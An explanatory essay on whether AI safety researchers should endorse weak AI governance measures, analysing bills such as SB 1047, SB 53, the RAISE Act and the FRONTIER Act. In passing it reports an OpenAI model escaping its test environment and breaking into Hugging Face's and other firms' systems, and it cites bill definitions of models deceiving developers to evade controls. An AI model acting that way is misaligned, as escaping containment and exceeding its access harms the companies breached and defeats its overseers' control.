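# When safety researchers should refuse to endorse weak AI governance measures

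## What an expert endorsement is and who asks for one

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Legislators, companies and campaigners often ask them to publicly support a law or promise, and the researchers frequently consider it too weak for the danger. Suppose a state legislator has written a bill that would require the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious accidents. Her office gives a researcher a week to decide whether to provide a sentence for a press release and ten minutes of committee testimony. He works on AI systems that could escape human control, and he thinks that publishing safety plans won't stop anyone from building one. The bill also wouldn't give anyone new power to halt anything.

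A request for an endorsement may start as a request for advice. On 19 November 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives released the outline of a bill on advanced AI. One of them, Don Beyer, said in a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the sponsors were continuing to "seek input on our forthcoming legislative text from experts and safety leaders". Experts can give that input without signing anything. But a researcher who has helped with a draft can expect the office to come back when it needs supporters, and may find it harder to say no by then.

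### The companies, the risks and the rules

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general AI models of the day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. It lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other frontier developers, along with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

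The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the think tank quotes, divides the risks into misuse (such as help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks), malfunction (including loss of human control over a system) and systemic effects (such as mass job loss). Arguments about whether to endorse weak rules mostly concern catastrophic misuse and malfunction. Loss of control is no longer purely theoretical. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of other companies. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Nichols (2026) described that incident as the first of a growing number of similar disclosures. People disagree about how bad things could get, and some researchers think human extinction is a real possibility.

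Few binding rules address these risks. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in early December. The main federal measure is a voluntary accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or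 €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also take measures against loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The US executive branch also reviews new frontier models before release, but it is hard to say how binding the rules are. An executive order of June 2026 provided for a "voluntary framework". A commentary at Just Security, a law and policy site, said that the order creates no mandatory licensing and that the administration could not lawfully have created such licensing without authority from Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed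 them from public access, and the Center for American Progress concluded that the framework had in effect become licensing. The administration had still not published the framework's text by 13 October. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's analysis, lists which models the framework covers as an unresolved question in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). An official who asked a researcher to endorse this system would be asking them to support a document that the public cannot read.

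### The terms

A *weak measure*, or half-measure, is a law, commitment, declaration or process that the expert judges insufficient for the risk it addresses. Experts differ on which measures are weak. Rugaber and colleagues asked two academics at the University of Southern California about the September accord. Shri Narayanan thought it was meant to balance regulation with the latitude that innovation needs. Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". If the White House asked both for a supporting quote, only Jia would have to decide whether to endorse a seemingly weak measure.

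*Endorsement* is public support for a measure, which an expert can give through a statement, a signature, testimony or visible participation. A researcher may join an advisory board only to advise, but the membership works as support once outsiders can see it. Private comments on a draft do not count as endorsement, at least until somebody mentions them in public.

*Refusal* means publicly withholding or withdrawing endorsement, with reasons. Staying silent is *abstention*, and so is declining privately, since nobody outside the conversation learns of it. Refusal is milder than opposition, because a researcher can decline to back a disclosure bill, explain why, and still hope it passes.

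*Conditional support* is endorsement that depends on named changes, or that states publicly what the measure fails to do. A letter to the leaders of the US Senate of 16 September 2026, available from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), shows how the first kind works. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed it before any particular bill was on the floor. They set out a "minimum threshold" for any federal framework:

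- The government, and not the companies, sets mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent auditors evaluate advanced models, and companies cannot opt out.
- Congress leaves states free to go beyond the federal rules. The signatories were guarding here against *legal pre-emption*, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one.

A senator who reads the letter knows roughly what it would take to get the signers' endorsement. The other kind of conditional support is easier to give. The researcher in the opening example could testify that the committee should pass the bill, but that the bill does nothing about loss of control.

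### What an endorsement does

An endorsement can help a measure pass only if someone with a vote is undecided and cares what researchers think. If a bill is sure to pass or sure to fail, even a distinguished researcher's endorsement won't change the outcome.

An endorsement can also lead non-experts to believe that the measure is adequate. Most legislators, journalists and voters cannot check whether a rule would contain a dangerous system, so they rely on the expert's name. This effect, *assurance* for short, does not depend on what the endorser meant. A newspaper reader may conclude that the measure is "safe enough" when the researcher meant only that it is "better than nothing".

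Finally, an endorsement can give the endorser access, such as a place in discussions of the next draft or information that outsiders don't get. Endorsers usually expect this access but seldom have a contract for it. The people who grant it can withdraw it, and they may not listen to the endorser.

These effects can easily occur separately, and the September accord is a clear example. The White House published deadlines for it on 3 December, and Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. An auditor who accepts does not help the accord pass, because the companies signed it in September. The auditor could gain considerable access, since the job is to test a company's internal controls. Public reassurance begins on the day the company announces the auditor's name, but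 no deadline sets when the auditors must finish their work, so the reassurance could come months before anyone has the findings.

Beyer's invitation is the opposite case, because an expert who sends private comments on the text gets some access and gives no assurance. An expert who testifies "pass this bill, it is not enough" is trying to help the bill pass while limiting how much assurance they give, but opponents can quote the second half of the sentence.

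The effects of an endorsement can differ further when a bill changes after an expert endorses it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California's 2025 AI safety law lost safety and liability provisions before enactment, after lobbying by the technology industry. An expert who endorses an early draft of any such bill has helped it advance, and the public may continue to take the endorsement as approval of a text the expert never saw.

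### Who asks, and what they want

Legislators seek expert endorsements to win votes and protect themselves from criticism. A quotation from a technical expert helps a bill's sponsor answer the charge that politicians do not understand the technology, and gives hesitant colleagues a reason they can cite for supporting the bill. Sponsors also want help with the text, particularly with definitions and thresholds that a company could otherwise evade. A researcher can provide either the endorsement or the help with the text without providing both.

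Companies want outsiders to confirm what they say about themselves, and a recent accord has made this a task with a deadline. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gave the accord's formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and described the American approach as self-regulatory. No regulator enforces the companies' promises under this approach, so those promises depend heavily on outside auditors. Companies may also ask researchers to comment on safety policies, or hire the researchers. The extreme case is safety-washing, which means presenting work, policies or people as evidence of more safety than they deliver, whether or not anybody intends it.

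The hosts of international AI summits want evidence that their meetings are serious. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India have held others since. Governments sign the main declarations, so researchers usually endorse a summit by visibly taking part, whether by sitting on a panel, writing a background report or commenting favourably to the press on the final day. This helps the host show that the summit is serious, even if the researcher never mentions the declaration.

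Standards bodies want experts' work as well as their names, because few people can work out what a valid test for a dangerous capability looks like. A researcher might reasonably regard this as technical work rather than an endorsement. That view depends on the body's independence, which can change after the researcher has joined. The US government's own centre for AI standards, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November 2026, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Anyone who had lent the centre their name because it was independent then had a reason to reconsider.

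Campaigners want many signatories from varied backgrounds, including a few famous names. In the letter that Nichols covered, more than 400 scientists called for an international body to standardise how developers contain their models during tests and to keep a record, eventually public, of containment failures. One signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said that the drafters had first talked with people in both the AI and security communities. The headline named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Most of the other signatures only added to the count, so each probably had little effect on policy.

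### The range of positions

Experts who receive such requests give three broad kinds of answer, and the same person may give different ones in different cases.

Some people support whatever measures they can get. They might want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and still welcome a disclosure law because they think it helps a little and doesn't compete with any better measure. Hashim and colleagues, who are journalists, took a similar view of the bills in Congress, writing that none is perfect but that their introduction is "an immensely positive sign".

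Others support a weak measure while stating its limits. The signatories of ARI's letter did this in passing when they called the companies' voluntary transparency commitments "a step forward" but added that such commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

Still others reject any measure short of a halt or binding control. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and allies unveiled in September gives an idea of the standard held by those who want a halt. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). People who demand binding control often have a wider set of worries, including privacy and market power. Three members of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in June 2025 that weak regulation that legitimises the industry's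 conduct is as harmful as none (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*). They particularly feared a federal law that would require disclosure and then bar the states from asking for more.

These positions are less strict in practice than they appear in writing. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has campaigned for an international halt, signed the September letter to the Senate, though nothing in the letter's minimum threshold amounts to a halt.

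## How to judge whether a measure is too weak

Before judging a measure, a researcher should find out which version is current. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced a FRONTIER Act that would have stopped states from making certain AI safety rules. By December one of its authors had revised it to allow stronger state laws. Someone who endorsed "the FRONTIER Act" in July therefore supported a quite different law from someone who endorsed it in December.

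Once the researcher has the right text, or the sponsor's summary of it, seven questions cover most of what matters:

1. Whom does the measure cover?
2. What must they do?
3. What triggers the duty?
4. Who checks?
5. What does a breach cost?
6. Who can change the rules later?
7. Does the measure override stronger rules?

### Reading a bill with the seven questions

The July FRONTIER Act is a good text to practise on. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out its terms.

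The bill has three tiers of coverage. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. Only large developers must write and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, and only very large ones must let an outside body assess whether their precautions are good enough. Because both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, a company that spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would only have to publish the report and notify the government of serious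 incidents.

The second question is mostly whether companies must achieve something with their precautions or only describe them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires description. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which complies by publishing a bare framework that covers its risk practices in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The FRONTIER Act goes further for the top tier by requiring outside assessors to judge whether the company has reached "acceptable levels" of mitigation. But the bill defines acceptable as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that definition to justify considerable risk.

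The conditions that trigger a measure's provisions are easy to overlook. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If the bill had been law when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI would probably have had to report it. The Secretary could have suspended the model only after finding that harm on that much larger scale was happening or about to happen.

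The answer to the fourth question depends mainly on who pays and approves the checkers. An Illinois law requires audits of frontier developers, but the companies pay their own auditors, and the law gives no explicit power to write detailed audit rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license outside assessors, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on whether the assessors were still independent of the industry. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets a stricter test. The government would do the checking first, because no independent private market for it exists yet, and would only gradually hand it over to assessors the government has approved.

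Whether a penalty is too weak depends partly on the size of the company. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, reports that New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, carried penalties of between $10 million and $30 million. The upper figure is 30% of $100 million, the smallest training budget the bill covered, but 0.3% of the $10 billion in spending that marks FRONTIER's top tier. FRONTIER's own penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, which adds up quickly if a breach continues. It also matters what the penalty is for. In an earlier draft of the same bill, Bullock found that the government could punish a company for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

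The power to change the rules later can make up for a weak start. Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and tighten them as officials learned more. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If training became cheaper and a smaller company built a dangerous model, Congress would probably have to pass another law to bring that company into the upper tiers.

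### Weak but additive, weak and displacing

The seventh question is often decisive. A weak measure is *additive* if it leaves in place every stronger rule and everyone's power to make one, and *displacing* if it removes any of these. For example, a state law that requires disclosure is additive, however little it achieves, if the country has no other AI safety law. A federal law with the same requirement is displacing if it also bars states from requiring more.

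The wording of a pre-emption clause can determine how many state laws it displaces. The Great American AI Act, the draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act, would have pre-empted for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock notes that in other federal laws, a clause covering laws "relating to" a subject reaches very far, while "expressly regulates" reaches only laws that name the subject. No existing pre-emption statute contains "specifically regulating", so judges would have no direct precedent, and he expects them to look at what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, when it blocked a Californian ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only federal law could do.

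On that reading, the draft would have removed far more than the three state laws on catastrophic risk. It would almost certainly have removed a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have removed state laws on chatbots and children, where companies can comply only by changing how they train a model. A researcher who cares only about loss of control still has a reason to mind this, because child safety groups are powerful allies and will fight a bill that removes their laws. Bullock thinks the greater loss would have been the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be harder to deny.

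A measure that displaces other rules can still be worth having. Bullock would accept "one-to-one" pre-emption, in which a federal audit regime replaces state audit rules, federal incident reporting replaces state incident reporting, and all other state rules stay in force. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, offered a rule of thumb in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026): "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts".

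A bill can displace existing federal powers as well as state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. The bill would probably have prevented officials from doing that again on those grounds. Some would welcome this, since the June action gave the company no due process, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants the government to have as many ways as possible to stop a model.

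A close reading of a measure's text won't reveal all its effects, though. Microsoft supported a Washington state law on facial recognition that provided for optional audits and consultation, while many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology. Brennan and colleagues present this as a soft measure that undercut a bolder one. A law can have that effect without forbidding a ban. We need experiments and historical evidence to tell whether weak laws commonly reduce the demand for strong ones.

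### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, did well on most of the seven questions. It required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write and publish a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent large-scale disasters, be able to shut the model down, and undergo yearly outside audits. It let the state attorney general sue, but not private parties. It was also additive, since no state then had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk.

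Many safety researchers backed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, while admitting that it was modest. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig strongly supported it in an August 2024 letter, which called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety officially co-sponsored the bill.

In July 2024, Anthropic instead told the legislature that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. Anthropic wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. It also wanted the state to rely mainly on penalties after a disaster, with much less enforcement beforehand, because it thought officials could not yet prescribe good safety practices in such a young field.

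Legislators accepted part of this in August. They removed the agency and the criminal penalties, and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. They also changed the standard for companies from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain.

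This conditional support was fairly effective. Anthropic said what it wanted, got a good part of it, and then told the governor how far the changes had altered its view. But the conditions mostly made the bill weaker. Penalties after a disaster may deter a careless company from a billion-dollar accident, but they are little use against an irreversible loss of control over AI, which many safety researchers worry about most. An undecided researcher who followed Anthropic's lead would have helped remove the preventive powers they had the most reason to keep.

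Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". People who refuse to endorse weak measures often raise the same worry, and it is a fair one. But no stronger law followed the veto. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires less of AI companies.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

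SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on new models, and to tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects some whistleblowers. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before passing the bill. Two groups that work on AI safety policy, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored it. Anthropic endorsed it without conditions this time, calling it "a solid path" to governing AI thoughtfully, though it said it would prefer a federal law.

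How weak SB 53 looks depends on what one expects from a first law. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk, also approves of the law's light requirements, even though a cursory document from xAI is enough to satisfy them. He says the state laws were meant as a foundation for later ones. If that is right, the case for endorsing SB 53 depends heavily on states remaining free to pass them.

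New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. By Salib's account, it mainly required developers who spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and put in place "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The bill also prohibited the release of a model that posed such a risk. Hinton and Bengio supported it in this form.

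Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the prohibition on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bullock describes the resulting transparency provisions as substantially identical to California's. The amended law is better in one respect, because New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules under it, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can use this power very forcefully against software companies in California.

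Both versions added to existing law, but they call for different endorsements. The first required developers to keep risk down and banned them from releasing models that failed this requirement. The second is largely a transparency law, and someone who wanted the ban could reasonably have said in December that they still welcomed the law but no longer saw it as a limit on dangerous models.

### The federal moratorium and the Great American AI Act

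In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. After doubts arose about whether the proposal met Senate budget rules, a Senate committee made compliance a condition for states to receive federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July. By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

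The moratorium is easy to reject using the seven questions. It would have required nothing of AI companies, so there would have been nothing to trigger, check or punish. It would also have overridden almost every state law written specifically for AI, and Bullock says it would have replaced them "with essentially nothing". Because it was not even a partial measure, people who accept nearly any partial measure had no reason to accept it on those grounds.

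The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft Trahan and Obernolte published on 4 June 2026, was much harder to judge. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, and provided for outside audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, it would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defended it in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) as raising the leading state rules to nationwide standards.

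Safety groups mostly refused to support it. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called pre-emption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the pre-emption. Massachusetts groups, including Common Cause and the Disability Law Center, also wrote to ask Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

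Bullock gave the most detailed judgement. He thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed, but would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged. He argued that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, only the federal government will have the expertise and authority to deal with it. Because the government cannot build that expertise in months, he thought it should start now, even with imperfect powers. But he objected that the draft's broad pre-emption might keep rules suited to 2026 in place indefinitely, because Congress passes AI laws much less readily than the states do. He asked for narrower pre-emption, better protection for whistleblowers and a clear penalty for companies that ignore their auditors.

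### What the July revision won over

The sponsors replaced the draft with the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. They narrowed pre-emption to catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and expressly preserved state laws protecting minors. They also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

Several critics changed their position. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called the new text "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but noted that it still had flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it "very much a step in the right direction", with important issues remaining. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Trahan's office chose which reactions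 to publish, so the collection probably makes opinion look warmer than it was. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also supported the bill, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. In ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Carson welcomed some of the changes but said that "key concerns remain", and ARI objected that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

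This is quite good evidence that refusing with reasons can improve a text, because the critics had named a clause and the sponsors narrowed it. It is weaker evidence that refusal works in general, because Trahan and Obernolte had published the draft to get comments. Private advice might have produced some of the same changes.

The critics then raised their demands. Encode had praised the July bill, and Public Knowledge had supported it, though it barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas. In September, both groups signed a letter to Senate leaders that set a minimum threshold for a federal law and called on Congress to let states go beyond federal rules. They had in effect gone from asking whether a bill improved on the last draft to applying a standard that the July bill did not meet. That is sensible when the politics change, but a legislator who relied on their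 earlier reactions might disagree.

### Anthropic's draft and the December bills

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives a good example of a measure that is both weak and displacing. It discusses a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October 2026 after it leaked. The draft required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm of blocking the model, but Calvin noted that nothing told it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Because the draft barred Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and also pre-empted state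 laws on frontier AI, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

Hashim did find some provisions better than FRONTIER's, including those on company security and on AI systems that do AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Three more proposals were under consideration by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Hashim and colleagues compared them and judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

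| Proposal (2026) | Who checks the companies | How the government can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed private assessors | Temporary emergency order from Commerce | Barred in three areas |
| Anthropic draft, October | Self-certified private evaluators | Commerce must convince a court | Barred for frontier AI |
| FRONTIER, revised | Private assessors | Commerce can block dangerous models | Allowed |
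| MONITOR | Private assessors | No release without approval | Allowed |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce can block release or issue an emergency order | Allowed |

The revised FRONTIER Act still falls short of the September letter's threshold because it contains no binding federal safety standards. SAFE AI comes much closer. It would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release.

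Someone who used only the seven questions might miss SAFE AI's main weakness, its timetable. Commerce would get its emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Those measures would come too late if dangerous systems arrive within a year, so a researcher who expects that has most reason to read the emergency powers closely.

None of these proposals is law. The July bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, and SAFE AI is a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. An expert who endorses one of them now would be wise to name the version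 and the provisions they support.

### The bird in the hand and the weak federal law

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in June 2025 that people who worry about AI catastrophe keep opposing the bills that address it. He meant Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticised SB 1047 or the RAISE Act for vague terms, overstretched enforcers and burdens on smaller developers. Salib answered that these complaints apply to almost any law. He argued that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if you can describe a better one and have reason to think somebody will offer it. He saw no sign that Congress would. Waiting was also very risky, he thought, because four years is a very long time in AI. If state laws later became a tangle, Congress could pre-empt them.

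Salib's three opponents thought the bills were badly designed, not that they were too weak. His argument still partly applies here, because a researcher who thinks the RAISE Act is too weak also has to ask what else is available and how long it would take. But his praise for the bills as "light-touch" will not reassure a reader who wants stronger ones.

Brennan and colleagues had argued against weak regulation a week earlier, in response to Amodei's article calling for transparency rules. They agreed that disclosure was necessary and urgent, but feared that AI companies would write the federal law that displaced stricter state laws. They also doubted that industry support would last. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision in SB 1047.

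The two articles conflict less than their titles suggest. Salib defends a state law that displaces no other laws, Brennan and colleagues attack a federal law that would displace a great deal of state law, and all of them opposed the moratorium. They would be more likely to disagree about a bill like the July FRONTIER Act, which offered real federal powers in exchange for some state ones. Salib's test favours accepting such a bill if nothing better is coming. Brennan and colleagues would want to know who wrote it and what the states would lose.

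Later events partly support each side. Salib was right that Congress would not soon pass an AI safety law. But three serious federal bills without pre-emption appeared within eighteen months, so a critic who held out for a better text in 2025 or in July 2026 eventually saw one. The fear of a company-written federal law also looks reasonable after Anthropic's October draft. On the other side, Bullock points out that the executive branch will go on dealing with dangerous models case by case, under powers Congress never designed for the purpose, so refusing a federal law no longer keeps things as they are. He thinks that makes doing nothing indefensible.

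The text of a law is also usually not enough to show that the law is "as bad as none". A federal disclosure rule may well be worse than no rule if it overrides better state laws. If it overrides nothing, the public gets slightly more information and keeps the same legal powers. The rule can then be as bad as no rule only if it makes people less willing to demand a stronger one, or leads them to trust companies they shouldn't.

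## Whether weak measures block or prepare stronger ones

A weak measure that leaves every legal power in place can still affect whether a stronger one follows. *Crowding out* happens when a weak measure lowers the demand for a stronger one, or the chance of getting it. A *stepping-stone effect* happens when a weak measure raises that chance. Both can happen at once. For example, a disclosure law might reassure voters while giving legislative staff the incident reports they need to write a tougher bill.

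Experts have a reason to refuse even an additive measure if they think weak measures often block stronger ones, and a reason to endorse almost any measure that isn't displacing if they think weak measures often prepare the way for stronger ones. Most of the evidence that could settle which effect is more common comes from environmental policy.

### How each effect would work

A weak measure can start to crowd out stronger ones when people believe that somebody has dealt with the problem. Suppose a state requires AI companies to publish safety plans. A voter hears that an AI safety law has passed and starts worrying about something else. Her representative gets fewer letters about AI. When a bill for binding safety standards comes up a year later, he sees little reward for supporting it, and the companies are lobbying hard against it.

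Political effort is also limited. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and a sponsor can ask colleagues for only so many favours. Campaigners who spent a year on the disclosure law may have no money left for the next bill. These limits mostly affect the people who run campaigns, since a researcher who signs a letter gives up perhaps an afternoon.

A weak law may also leave legislators less willing to pass a stronger one. They may ask why they need another AI law, and opponents can suggest waiting a few years to see how the first one works.

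When a weak measure leads to a stronger one, the process often starts with a new institution, such as the office of Under Secretary in the July FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary could have tightened the rules without going back to Congress. Officials who have spent two years reading companies' safety plans can also tell legislators what the plans leave out.

Weak measures can also prepare for stronger ones by producing new information. In the online forum essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that published safety tests and whistleblower protection would make alarming AI behaviour more likely to become known, which might persuade governments to pause development. Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, and he notes that a ban would need some way of monitoring who can build advanced systems. A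 weak law could set up that monitoring early. He expects less from incident reporting, because there may be no incidents before it is too late, or nobody may detect them.

A first law also sets a precedent that makes it harder for opponents to argue that no state should regulate frontier AI. But it can also limit how strict later laws are. That looks a lot like what happened when New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match SB 53, although Governor Hochul might have insisted on a weaker bill even without SB 53.

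Finally, a weak measure can create supporters for a stronger one. Climate policy researchers call doing this deliberately *policy sequencing*. A government starts with measures that benefit some group, then relies on that group's support when it proposes something costlier. Germany's guaranteed prices for renewable electricity helped build a wind and solar industry that had good reason to lobby for more climate policy. Mandatory AI audits might similarly build an auditing industry that supports stronger rules, though auditors paid by the companies they audit may prefer lenient ones.

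### What company promises do to support for a ban

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports the most extensive experiments on crowding out. They involved voters, environmental activists and government officials, and tested whether companies can head off strict laws by restraining themselves modestly.

Each participant considered several proposals from a set of six, including bans on bluefin tuna sales and on certain insecticides. One was a government ban on plastic containers for packaged food and drink. After participants gave their opinion of this ban, the researchers asked them to suppose that companies had voluntarily agreed to use more recycled plastic, and then asked about the ban again. The companies' promise was either demanding (at least 70% recycled content) or modest (at least 30%), and either all companies or only half of them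 made it.

*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) gives the sample sizes and detailed results. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition. The researchers also surveyed 923 federal, state and local officials. The table shows how far support for regulation fell on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges cover results for the first, second and third proposals each person considered.

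| Group | All companies, demanding promise | All companies, modest promise | Half of companies, either promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 20–21 points | 13–16 points | 1–3 points |
| Petition signatories | 17–19 points | 10–13 points | Almost no change |
| Officials | 11–12 points | 7–10 points | Little or no change |

Support also fell substantially among 1,708 members of the public, who hardly distinguished between demanding and modest promises.

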